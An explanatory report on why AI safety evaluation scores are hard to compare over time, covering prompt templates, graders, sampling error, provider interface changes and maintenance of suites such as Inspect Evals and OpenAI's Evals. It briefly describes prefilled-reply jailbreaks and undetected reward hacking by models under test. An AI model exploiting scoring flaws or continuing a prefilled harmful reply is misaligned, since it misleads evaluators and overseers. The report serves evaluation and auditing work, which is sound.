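# Comparing AI safety evaluation results over time as provider interfaces and benchmark code change

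## What a safety evaluation score depends on

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when its answers or actions could cause harm. One common evaluation for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses a fixed list of harmful requests. Evaluators send each request to the model, judge whether it complied, and publish the percentage of requests it complied with. A model that complies with 40 of 400 requests scores 10%, and lower scores indicate safer behavior.

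Developers compare such percentages over time when they call a new model safer than its predecessor, and government institutes do so when they publish trends, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its Frontier AI Trends Report. Auditors, who check a company's claims from outside, may have one result from last year and one from this month, and have to decide whether the system got safer or the test got easier. They have little settled practice to follow. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

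The comparison is hard because the percentage depends on a good deal besides the model.

### From one request to a percentage

An evaluation suite is a shared collection of tests with their data, prompts and scoring code. One request in a suite might ask a model to write a message that tricks office workers into giving up their passwords. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a suite with 400 text requests in categories from cybercrime to copyright violation. *Announcing Inspect Evals*, written by Allaire for the UK institute, introduced a larger collection with dozens of evaluations from many contributors. Maintainers correct and replace items in such collections, so some give each test a comparability version, a number that goes up whenever a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones.

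A prompt template surrounds the request with other text, often including a system message, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. The harness is the software that assembles this text, sends it to the model, runs any tools, collects the answers and computes the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source harness, divides a test into a dataset of prompts, "solvers" that call the model and "scorers" that grade the answers.

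Small choices at this step can change the result substantially. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack against one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with Meta's recommended template, 85% with a popular library's default template, and 47% with no system message. An attack that depends on exact strings of text is probably more sensitive to these choices than a plain request, so these gaps are more a warning than an estimate of the usual effect. The harness also keeps changing. Recent release notes from the UK AI Security Institute list support for a new OpenAI model alongside fixes to caching and file permissions.

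The assembled prompt then goes to the provider interface (API), the requests, settings and response formats that outside software uses to reach a company's hosted model. Two settings matter in almost every test. The temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and the length limit caps the answer. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the length limit, the measured success of attacks changed by up to 30% under older graders that search for fixed phrases, so they fixed the limit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Published reports often omit such details. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, check new implementations of published tests against the original results and investigate any gap above 5%. They have to investigate fairly often because the original researchers didn't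 report the temperature or the exact address they sent requests to.

An evaluator knows the model behind an interface only by its name. The name may be a snapshot, a dated identifier that the provider says refers to one fixed version, or an alias, a general name that the provider can redirect to a different version. Names ending in "-latest", which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's own examples, are aliases. Two people who use the same alias a year apart may well test different models. A snapshot gives better protection against this, but the evaluator still has to trust the provider's claim that the version is fixed. A silent update is an unannounced change to a hosted model, or to how the provider serves it, that leaves the name the same. Retirement is the date after which a provider no longer answers requests for a model.

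The password request may not reach the model. Companies put filters around their models that block some requests on the way in and some answers on the way out. Mazeika and colleagues count these filters as system-level defences, separate from the refusals that developers train into the model. An outside tester usually sees only the combined effect. If a company tightens its filter, the rate of harmful answers may fall without any change to the model.

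Every reply goes to a grader, which is a rule, classifier or language model that decides whether the reply counts as harmful, correct or a refusal. *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring safety through refusals, describes a typical grader, a small language model trained to give each answer a 1 if it directly helps with the harmful request and a 0 if it does not. The wording of the grader's instructions determines how it scores unusual replies. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of graders, reproduces the instructions for one called StrongREJECT, which count an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. This is sensible when a model changes the subject, but it also means that an empty reply caused by a filter or a connection fault can be counted as safe behaviour.

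Grading instructions meant to be equivalent can produce very different scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests and had one language model grade the same stored answers under twelve differently worded instructions. The share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by about two percentage points for GPT-4.1, so no single correction factor could adjust both models' scores.

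The last step is to average the scores by adding up the 1s and dividing by the number of answers. The result depends partly on how a team handles unreadable verdicts. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the software could not read, but another team might have counted them as safe or asked again. Anyone checking later what happened in a run needs the run log, which is the stored record of one evaluation run with its settings, prompts, raw answers and scores. Even a good log can be incomplete because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error.

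### Repeating a run, getting a similar score, comparing two scores

Three questions about an old score are easy to confuse: whether anyone can repeat the run exactly, whether a repeat would give a similar score, and whether the old score can be validly compared with a new one produced under different conditions.

Repeating an evaluation exactly requires the same code, settings, model, filter and grader. For a hosted model, the evaluator controls the code, the settings and perhaps the grader, and the company controls the rest. Once the company retires the model, exact repetition is impossible. It is often impossible before then too, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently on two days, even with the temperature set to zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which differences in computing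 infrastructure alone produced accuracy scores with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

Whether a repeat would give a similar score is partly a matter of statistics. Any list of 400 requests is a sample from all the harmful requests that someone could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different percentage. The standard error measures the typical size of that accident. For a score built from yes-or-no verdicts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

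standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of harmful answers and n the number of requests. With 10% harmful answers on 400 requests, that is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 400, or 0.015: one and a half percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from roughly 7% to 13%.

The difference between two scores includes the sampling error of both. If two models each score near 10% on separate samples of 400 requests, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. Many suites are smaller. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size of safety datasets at 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and at 100 prompts the standard error of a single 10% score is already three points. Miller recommends comparing models request by request when both answered the same requests. This usually reduces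 the margin of error, because models tend to fail on the same items.

The simple standard error formula can give a result that is too large or too small. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes performance on one fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error suits the wider population, but it is too large for a rerun of the identical 400 requests because the choice of requests no longer varies. It can be too small when requests are related, as with five rewordings of one request, because the formula assumes that they are independent. In one reading test whose questions came in groups, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the simple one.

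The formula also leaves out the grader. Messing estimated how much scores vary with the choice of grader and the wording of prompts, and found naive standard errors 53 to 70% too small in his applications to safety and political ideology. On 141 safety items, the choice among three graders was the largest single source of variance. Sending more requests does not reduce that part of the error. Using the same grader for both runs removes much of it from the comparison, but the grader may still be wrong.

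*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It recommends that grading always be the same for all the models being compared. The conditions in which the models answer may differ if the purpose requires it, for example when evaluators want each model's best performance and no single prompt suits them all. The guide deals mainly with capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the same reasoning applies to refusal tests. An old score is comparable with a new one when the differences in conditions either serve the question being asked or are too small to affect the answer.

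A team can meet that standard without repeating the old run. Suppose a team tested model A in March on 400 requests and found 10% harmful answers. By September the provider has retired A, so nobody can run it again, and the harness has a new version. The team tests the successor, model B, with the same requests and grader, and finds 4%. But in March the team had also tested model C, an older snapshot from the same provider that is still available. C gave 48 harmful answers in March and 49 in September, and the verdict was the same on 395 of the 400 requests.

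Model C is the anchor model here. Evaluators test it under both the old and the new conditions, and the change in its score, a quarter of a point, measures the effect of the conditions. The gap between A and B is six points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three and a half. If the new harness would have changed A's score about as much as it changed C's, evaluators can plot the 10% and the 4% on the same chart.

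Conversely, a team with its own copy of an open model, the original code and the original grader might reproduce every answer behind an old score of 10%. That score still wouldn't be comparable with another laboratory's 4% if that laboratory had worded its grader's instructions differently.

### The order of checks

Someone with an old result and a new one can work along the path of the request:

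1. Code: did the requests, the template, the settings or the scoring code change between the runs?
2. Interface: did the provider accept the same settings both times, and did they have the same effect?
3. Model: did each name refer to the version that the evaluator believes it did, behind the same filter?
4. Grader: did the same rule or model, with the same instructions, judge both sets of answers?

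The order of the checks matters because a change at an early stage of the evaluation can look like a change at a later one. A lost system message can produce the same results as a less safe model, and an evaluator who starts with the model will spend days investigating the wrong cause. Code also comes first because it is easy to check. An evaluator can compare two versions of a file, but nobody outside the company can inspect a hosted model. The grader can wait until last because a good run log preserves the model's answers, so a team can grade them again without querying the old model.

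Scores can sometimes still be compared after a check fails. If the suite has changed, the team can test new models with the old version (freezing) or retest old models with the new version (backfilling). Backfilling is possible only if the old models are still available. If they are not, the remaining option is linking, which means estimating how scores from the two versions correspond.

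## When an evaluation suite loses or changes its maintainer

The code behind a published test needs regular maintenance even if the test itself is meant to stay the same. It relies on software libraries that other people update and data that other people store, and someone has to adapt it when these change. If the maintainer leaves or runs out of money, the test may well stay online and keep returning scores, and its users may not learn that the maintainer has gone or lost funding.

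Three sets of evaluation tools lost or changed maintainers in 2025 and 2026. Inspect Evals, a collection built around the UK AI Security Institute's harness, ran short of staff, stopped accepting new code and now has a different maintainer. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals platform for closure. It also stopped updating simple-evals, the code it used for many of its published scores, but left it online.

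### Inspect Evals outgrows its staff

The UK AI Security Institute started Inspect Evals in 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation whose engineers and volunteers wrote and reviewed much of the code. *About the Register*, the maintainers' account of the project, dates the launch to May 2024, when the collection was a handful of examples, while Arcadia Impact dates the official launch to November 2024. Before Inspect Evals, anyone who wanted to run a published test usually had to use research code that its authors no longer maintained.

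The collection grew from about 70 evaluations in mid-2025 to more than 90 that September and more than 120 by May 2026. Its users included the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the think tank RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

From January 2025 the UK institute paid Arcadia Impact to manage the collection. More users and contributors meant more code to review, and Arcadia asked to expand from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but it received only enough funding for 1.2. The institute had budget constraints, and 20% value added tax now came out of the contract, which left about £53,000 for September to November 2025.

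In a public appeal that autumn, Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 and warned that without the money it might have to cut engineering so far that most reviews and bug fixes would nearly stop. It had promised contributors a first response to new code within three days, follow-up replies within 24 hours, and a response to bug reports within three days. Going by past data, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to keep those promises more than 80% of the time, before allowing for urgent requests or growth in demand, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

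The appeal reached its target. Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, two AI safety researchers with grant money to distribute, contributed $10,000 and the final $20,000, and both said a larger funder should take over. A few small grants helped keep the collection, which testers in two governments relied on, going for three months.

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. Anyone who writes a new test must now keep it in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it, which the maintainers list in a public register. Existing tests stay in the collection and should work as before.

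By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. The package page for that month's release, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), still lists the institute as author and lists Generality Labs as maintainer only in the description further down. The page also sets out a stricter policy on changes, under which only contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance may submit code. Anyone else who finds a fault has to report it and upload run logs that demonstrate it.

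This policy probably saves a small team a lot of reviewing, and a log is better evidence of a fault than a description. But users who have already written a fix can no longer simply send it in. Some will apply it to their own copy, and their scores will come from code that nobody else has.

### OpenAI's hosted Evals platform

Users of Inspect Evals can keep a copy of the code, but with OpenAI's Evals platform, the whole test was stored on the company's servers. According to the platform's guide, a user defined the test data format, uploaded a file of test cases, chose graders, started a run and looked up the results. The platform could also run other companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, so a team could have kept an entire comparison between companies there.

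OpenAI announced the closure on 3 June 2026. *Deprecations*, the company's list of planned closures, gives 31 October as the date existing tests became read-only and 30 November as the shutdown date for the dashboard and the interface. The tests' graders were to be removed too. OpenAI also set 30 November as the final date for reusable prompts, stored texts that a program can call up by an identifier. A test that used one still has the identifier in its code, but unless someone copied the text, nobody can tell what the model was asked.

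Evals very likely closed on schedule on 30 November, though the evidence is indirect. In November OpenAI was listing the platform as read-only, so the October step had gone ahead. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026), published the day before the deadline, still gave 30 November as the closing date for Evals, reusable prompts and Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling AI agents. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* later confirmed that Agent Builder was off from that date but did not mention Evals. OpenAI had announced the closures of Evals and Agent Builder together, in an update to its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), and had told users that neither product would be available from 30 November.

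Agent Builder's code export didn't include saved tests. Infobae relayed advice from Pasquale Pillitteri, an Italian developer, to copy test cases and grading criteria out of Evals separately before the deadline.

OpenAI told users to move to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps a test in a configuration file and runs it from the command line. OpenAI had announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo (Techzine, *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*). OpenAI's guide to the move (2026) describes rebuilding each test by hand. The user writes the prompts, model choice, test cases and grading rules into a new file, then runs the test and checks that it behaves as expected. The new run has no connection to runs completed on the old platform.

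The guide warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems, which matters to anyone with an old Evals result. A similarity grader measures how close an answer is to a model answer, and two programs can calculate this in slightly different ways. If the pass mark is 0.80, an answer that scores 0.81 on one system and 0.79 on the other changes from a pass to a fail, although neither the model nor its answer has changed.

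OpenAI also advises users to validate any grader they recreate, especially one that uses a language model, before relying on it to decide whether a system has got worse. The most direct way is to run the new grader on the old answers and see how often its verdicts match the old ones. A team can do this only if it saved the answers before the platform closed. If it kept only the final percentage, it cannot tell whether a new score differs because of the model or because of the rebuilt test.

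Moving to Promptfoo leaves users better protected if a tool is dropped again. OpenAI could stop maintaining Promptfoo too, but users would still have the configuration file on their own disks.

### simple-evals and other frozen tests

OpenAI published *simple-evals* so that outsiders could see how it arrived at the accuracy figures it released with new models. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in a notice at the top of the repository that it would no longer update it for new models or results. OpenAI said it would still use the repository to host reference implementations, which is code published by a test's developers to show exactly how the test should work, for three benchmarks: HealthBench, which tests answers about health; BrowseComp, which tests web browsing; and SimpleQA, which tests answers to short factual questions.

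OpenAI had already warned in the project's description that it would not actively maintain the code or monitor reports of problems, though it might accept bug fixes.

Frozen code is useful to someone who wants to know how OpenAI produced a 2025 score, but they still have to read the footnotes. The results table has a single column for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a score of 75.9 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 96.4 for o1. According to a footnote, OpenAI tested o1 and later models on MATH-500, a newer set that it describes as equivalent to the original. The 20-point gap is far too large to come from the change of problems alone, but the system messages also differed. GPT-4o's told it that it was a helpful assistant, while o1 got none because models in its series didn't support one. Another footnote mentions a change to the rule for extracting the model's answer on GPQA,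 a science test, so an older copy of the code might give a different GPQA score.

These tests mostly measure capability, but safety tests get frozen too. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, used to rank models by how many seriously harmful answers they gave to 1,000 prompts. Ten full-time red teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour in order to expose it, wrote the prompts. The ranking, *Adversarial Robustness*, is now labelled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)".

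The page still defines high and low harm, so readers can interpret the old ranking. It also shows that only high harm affected the ranking, which matters when comparing it with a test that counts every harmful answer. But it has no scores for 2026 models that an auditor could compare with the old ones.

### How unmaintained code decays

A test's behaviour can change even if nobody edits its code. Most evaluation code uses dozens of libraries, and a developer can require an exact version of each (pinning) or set only a minimum version. According to the UK AI Security Institute's package page, inspect-evals 0.30.0 pins one of its direct dependencies, sets only a minimum for most of the others, including the Inspect harness, and sets no version for two. Two people who install the same release six months apart may therefore run it with different versions of the harness and other libraries. The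 instructions for *simple-evals* tell the user to install OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries without specifying a version, which normally installs the newest one available.

The least dangerous result is that the test stops running. Arcadia Impact reports that some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets used in AI research, released version 4.0.0 of its software for loading them. A new version of Python can also break a test. SciKnowEval, a science test in Inspect Evals, can't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because a library it needs is installed only on older versions.

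The user sees an error message instead of a score, so there is nothing to misinterpret. But if two teams repair the test in different ways, they end up with two slightly different tests under the same name.

It is worse when an update changes the test and the run still finishes. Arcadia Impact also heard from users about evaluations that had begun to work differently without anyone noticing. It doesn't describe a case in detail, but a library that fills in prompt templates could start to treat blank lines differently, which would slightly change every prompt in the test. A tool might also start to time out sooner. The run would still produce the usual number of answers and a plausible score. Differences between the assembled prompts in the old and new logs, or a shift in an anchor model's score, would be signs of such a change.

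Faults like these can also make a model look safer than it is. Some safety tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer, so a low score is reassuring. But a model with broken tools will fail these tests even if it is capable of the task. Arcadia's users listed badly configured tools among the silent failures they had encountered. They also listed undetected reward hacking, which raises the score because the model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

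Test data can also disappear, because many tests download it when they run and its owner may later delete or correct it. Suppose 60 of the 400 requests in a test come from an outside dataset. In the old run, the model gave 40 harmful answers, 20 of them to those 60 requests, and scored 10%. If the dataset goes offline and the harness skips the missing items, the same model giving the same answers now has 20 harmful answers out of 340, or 5.9%. Someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that the rate of harmful answers had fallen by about two fifths.

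If items are missing from the dataset, the number of completed items will be smaller. If the dataset's owner has replaced some items with others, the count stays the same, and only a comparison of the texts will show the change. Inspect Evals also stores downloaded datasets on the user's machine, so an old computer may keep using last year's data while a new one downloads this year's.

Tests of computer hacking often depend on container images, which are packaged copies of a computer environment. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, downloads these images for its tasks. If an image is no longer available, the task ends in an error. If someone rebuilds the image with current software, the update may have removed the weakness that the model was supposed to exploit, making the task impossible. The sign of this is that every model now fails the task, including one that used to solve it.

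Tests that use the live web have a similar problem. When a page with the answer to a BrowseComp question disappears, the question becomes harder or impossible. The model's score goes down even though nothing in the repository has changed.

Known bugs also stay unfixed. Abbas and colleagues name buggy reference implementations as one of the main obstacles they met when adding published tests to Inspect Evals. An unfixed bug makes every score less accurate, but it does less harm to comparisons because it is present in both the old and new runs. It can still affect models unequally. For example, if a scoring rule searches for "Answer: B" and a newer model tends to write "The correct option is B", the rule marks the newer model wrong and an older model that uses the expected wording right. Someone has to read the answers alongside the scores to notice this.

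Finally, copies of a test diverge. Michael Schmatz, who works on cyber evaluations at the UK institute, wrote in support of Arcadia's appeal that CAISI had based its own version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. The Inspect Evals version was an adaptation of the original researchers' code. A correction to any of the three doesn't automatically reach the others, and a report that gives a "Cybench score" may not specify which version produced it. Sometimes the number of tasks or the wording of a prompt distinguishes the versions, but otherwise someone has to compare the files.

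### One maintained collection or many repositories

Decay was one reason for the change at Inspect Evals in May 2026. All the tests in a shared package have to work with the same set of libraries. If one test needs an old version of a library and another needs the new version, the maintainers have to either update the old test, which may change its results, or hold back the new one. The maintainers describe this as a conflict between keeping tests stable and reproducible and making them easy to use. Giving each test its own isolated environment would avoid the conflict, but they found this still too awkward for users.

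The maintainers' other reason was that requiring a thorough review of every submission discouraged contributors and took more time than a small team had. Users want tests they can trust, and thorough review was the only way the maintainers knew to provide them.

In the register, each test is kept in its owner's repository and has its own list of libraries, so an update to one test can't break another. To be listed, a repository must use Inspect, label its tests in the way Inspect recognises, include a standard file describing the package, and pin its external assets. Pinning addresses the problem of datasets that change under the same name, but it can't restore a dataset that its owner has deleted.

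The maintainers cite Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, as a precedent. The Helm project once kept all its installation packages in a single repository. When that repository grew too large to manage, the project moved the packages to their owners' repositories, with a central catalogue for finding them. This shows that such a move can work technically, but it is less reassuring about quality. Users usually see a faulty installation package fail, but they may not notice a faulty evaluation because it can still return a believable percentage.

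The register's checks are lighter than the old review. Inspect Evals calls the current checks "fairly minimal". Most results don't prevent a listing, but users can see them and judge the quality for themselves. The maintainers are considering a minimum standard for entry, but for now a listing isn't much evidence that a test gives correct scores.

The old review also had gaps. Running a full dataset to check a new implementation was expensive, so contributors often used a random subset, which Abbas and colleagues limited to $100 or 10 to 20% of the items. If a test has 400 requests and the score is 10%, checking a tenth of them gives a standard error of almost five percentage points. A check of that size would catch a badly broken test but could easily miss an error of several points. The team also had to repeat manual tests whenever the code changed. Even with this review, users at the UK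 institute and CAISI reported in September 2025 that they didn't fully trust the implementations and ran their own checks, so several teams did the same work.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that central repositories could become single points of failure, and that an error in one could reach everyone who used it. The register reduces that risk for individual tests, but not for Inspect itself, which they all still depend on.

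There are good reasons to accept that dependence. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the company replaced its own evaluation framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo expected to save effort on problems that every evaluator has to solve, such as isolating an AI agent from the rest of a computer, and to share tests with partners more easily. It also expected to have less control over the design, wait longer for new features, and possibly spend weeks moving its old tests across and finding new bugs. When an organisation compares results from before and after such a move, the new bugs are the main concern because any of them could look like a change in the models.

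For comparisons over time, the register is probably better for a test whose owner still maintains it. The test can keep its old libraries for as long as they can be installed, and other people's updates won't affect it. But researchers often move on after publishing, and then nobody is responsible for fixing the test. Inspect Evals had taken on that responsibility for dozens of tests. Under the register, some new tests may become the kind of abandoned research code that the collection was meant to replace.

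### Checks before trusting an old repository

An evaluator who wants to use an old repository for a new comparison can make these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Find out who maintains it now.** Read the notices at the top of the repository, then look at the date of the last release and at whether anyone answers bug reports. The author named on a package page may have handed the work to someone else. Open bug reports are worth reading in full, because one of them may describe a fault that affects the old score.

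2. **Identify the code behind the old result.** The best evidence is a commit, an identifier for one saved state of a repository. A release number is nearly as good. If the old report gives only the name of the test, look at the code as it stood on the date of the run and treat the match as a guess. Then compare the prompts, settings and scoring rules with the current ones. Inspect Evals gives its tests version numbers that help with this.

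3. **Recreate the old libraries.** Install the versions listed in the old log, or those that were current on the day of the run. Run a few items with them and a few with today's versions, and compare the prompts that reach the model. If the old libraries won't install, keep a note of every repair.

4. **Count and compare the items.** Check how many items each run attempted, how many it completed, and whether the texts are the same. If some have gone, recalculate both scores using only the items that both runs completed.

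5. **Score the old answers again.** Put the stored answers through the current scoring code. Where the scoring follows a fixed rule, any new verdict means that the rule or its software has changed. If a language model does the grading, the model may have changed as well, or the provider may have retired it.

6. **Read some of the transcripts.** Start with errors, empty answers and tasks that every model failed. The maintainers of Inspect Evals read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks, and the same reading will uncover broken tools and undeserved passes.

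7. **Rerun a model from the original results.** If a provider still offers one, test it on all the items, or on as many as the budget allows, and see whether its score agrees with the published one within the margin of error. If none is left, the earlier checks can still expose a fault, but they can't confirm that the test as a whole gives the scores it used to.

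## How a change in a provider's interface alters a run

A provider may change how it handles a request, so an evaluator can run last year's code with last year's libraries and still not repeat last year's test. The provider may reject a setting that it used to accept, or accept the setting but ignore it. Some of these changes stop the run with an error, while others let it finish with a plausible score.

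The best public record of such changes is probably the *Changelog* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps for its Inspect harness. Inspect connects to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than a dozen other providers, and its maintainers have to adapt it whenever one of them changes its interface. The *Changelog* gives the dates of Inspect releases, so a provider may have made its change days or months earlier.

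In many entries, a new model rejects a setting and every request fails, so the maintainers make Inspect leave the setting out and print a warning. Upgrading the harness then makes the run work again, but it also changes the test slightly, and the warning is easy to miss in a long log.

### Endpoints that disappear

In August 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove its Assistants API on 26 August 2026. The API kept a program's standing instructions, conversations and tools on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI recommends two newer interfaces, Responses and Conversations, in its place.

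A test that still calls a removed endpoint gets an error, which is hard to mistake for a safety result. Rewriting the test for the new interface is riskier, because someone has to decide where the system message goes, how much of the earlier conversation the model sees and which tools it can use. Any of these choices can change the score, as the missing system message did in Beyer and colleagues' test. While both endpoints are running, a team can measure the effect of the move by sending the same requests to the same model through each. Once the old endpoint is removed, the team can only compare new results with its old logs.

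When OpenAI closed its original fine-tuning endpoint in January 2024, customers lost the models they had trained through it. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, and safety researchers use it to test whether such training weakens a model's refusals. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. Until then, whether a team can repeat a fine-tuning experiment depends partly on its account history.

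A harness can also switch endpoints by default. Since December 2025, Inspect has sent requests for Mistral's models through the company's newer Conversations interface. In September 2026, it began using OpenAI's Responses interface for GPT-5 and later models reached through LiteLLM, a relay that gives many providers' models a common format. That change lets the models' reasoning carry over from one turn to the next. Evaluators who know about these defaults can turn them off.

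### Settings that a model refuses or ignores

The table lists changes that could affect a safety test of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, with the dates AISI recorded them. "Reasoning effort" sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and top-p limits the model's choice of next word to the more likely ones.

| Setting or feature | Models | What happens | Inspect release |
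|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, token probabilities | GPT-5.5 and later, when the evaluator sets no reasoning effort | OpenAI returned an error; Inspect now drops the settings with a warning | 3 September 2026 |
| Temperature and similar settings | Claude Opus 4.7 | Inspect prints a warning; it drops them for Claude 4.7 and later on Amazon's Bedrock service | 22 April and 16 May 2026 |
| A fixed token budget for reasoning | Claude 4.7 and later, including Claude 5 | Anthropic removed the control; Inspect stops with an error | 15 June 2026 |
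| Reasoning switched off | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | The models do not allow it | 22 September 2026 |
| "Minimal" reasoning effort | Gemini models that reject it | Inspect sends "low" instead, with a warning | 2 September 2026 |
| A forced tool call | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | The model decides for itself whether to call a tool | 2, 22 and 28 September 2026 |
| A request that ends with the model's own turn | Gemini | Google returns an error | 28 July 2026 |

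If the harness drops the temperature setting, the score can change even though the model and the requests are the same and the evaluator's configuration file still sets the temperature to zero. Suppose a test has 500 requests, and for 50 of them the model refuses four times in five at the provider's higher default temperature and complies otherwise. At temperature zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, a refusal, so those 50 requests add almost nothing to the harmful total. At the default temperature, they add about ten harmful answers, which raises the share of harmful answers by about two percentage points.

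The effect of Inspect's reasoning-effort setting has changed more than once. Until 23 May 2026, the setting silently had no effect on Claude 3.7 to 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. Inspect now converts it to a token budget for those models, from 2,048 tokens for "minimal" to 16,000 for "high" and 32,000 for the top levels. An evaluator who ran the same command with "high" in April and in June therefore allowed these models different amounts of reasoning. For OpenAI models, the same May release turned "max" into the next level down, "xhigh", and in July Inspect started to pass "max" through unchanged to GPT-5.6 and later. More reasoning might make a model better at recognising a harmful request or better at carrying it out, so it is hard to guess which way these changes would shift a safety score.

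When an evaluator leaves a setting unspecified, a change to its default can alter the run. In October 2025, Inspect raised its default length limit for Claude 4 models to 32,000 tokens. A month later, it turned on interleaved thinking for them by default, which lets a model reason between tool calls. A report that lists only the settings the team chose would omit both changes.

### Token probabilities and prefilled replies

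Some tests use the probabilities a model gives to tokens instead of the answer it writes. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and other tests use token probabilities to measure how predictable a passage is to the model. Both need the provider to return the probabilities, and providers do so for fewer models than they once did. In November 2025 AISI noted that OpenAI's Responses interface didn't return them for reasoning models. A month later Inspect supported them for GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be switched off.

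Missing token probabilities are usually easy to notice when all of them are absent, but harder when only some are. Since 30 August 2026, Inspect's predictability scorers have marked items with no probabilities as unscored and given a reason. Before that, they returned NaN ("not a number"). Until September 2026, Inspect's connection to Together, a company that hosts open models, cut the list of alternative tokens to one without warning, so a scorer that needed to compare "A" with "B" would have received only the more likely token.

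A team that loses access to the probabilities can ask the model to write its answer and then read the letter from the text. This is a reasonable test, but the model may refuse, explain itself at length or use an unexpected format, none of which could happen in the old version. The team needs to run an anchor model on both versions before putting the two sets of scores in the same chart.

Prefilling has a similar problem. The evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and the model continues from there. Red teamers use this as an attack because a model that appears to have begun complying is more likely to continue. According to Google's error message, Gemini does not support requests that end with a model turn, which is how a prefilled reply is usually sent. The error itself does not distort a comparison, but a team may work around it by moving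 the opening words into the user's message while keeping the test's name. The new version is probably a weaker attack, and the rate of harmful replies may fall for that reason alone.

### Reasoning that uses up the limit

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before their answer. The provider may hide this reasoning but still count it towards the length limit. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the evaluator gets an empty answer.

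HarmBench's limit of 512 tokens dates from a time when most models began with the answer. A reasoning model can use all 512 tokens on reasoning before it writes a visible word. Raising the limit fixes this but lets the model write a longer answer than older models could, and the extra length alone can change the score. A fair compromise is to raise the limit but give the grader only the first 512 tokens of the visible answer.

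Time limits can distort results in the same way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audited an earlier study of how consistently language models describe the structure of a prompt. An earlier version of that study had called the models of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, "structurally inaccessible". One DeepSeek model had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. A later check found that the program sending the requests gave up after 60 seconds, with no option to wait longer, and logged any slower response as a connection failure. Both companies make models that reason at length and so may take longer than that to respond. The study was not a safety test, but the same fault could occur in one.

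Sarkar then sent one prompt to 11 available models under two length limits. Eight failed to produce valid output at 1,500 tokens but succeeded at 8,000, although the old program would have discarded one of those answers because it took 77.7 seconds. The other three succeeded at both limits. Two of these wrote no reasoning, but the third wrote nearly as much as the typical model in the group that failed, so the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain why some models failed at the lower limit.

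The probe doesn't establish what went wrong in the original study, because the old program set no length limit, the probe's prompt was simpler than the original task, and the provider had since retired the original models. Sarkar withdrew the finding and called the cause unresolved, but named the timeout as the most likely explanation. The evaluator's software may likewise have caused a "model unavailable" error in other old results. If a program like this one had run a harmful-request test and counted failures as refusals, the slowest reasoning models would have looked the safest.

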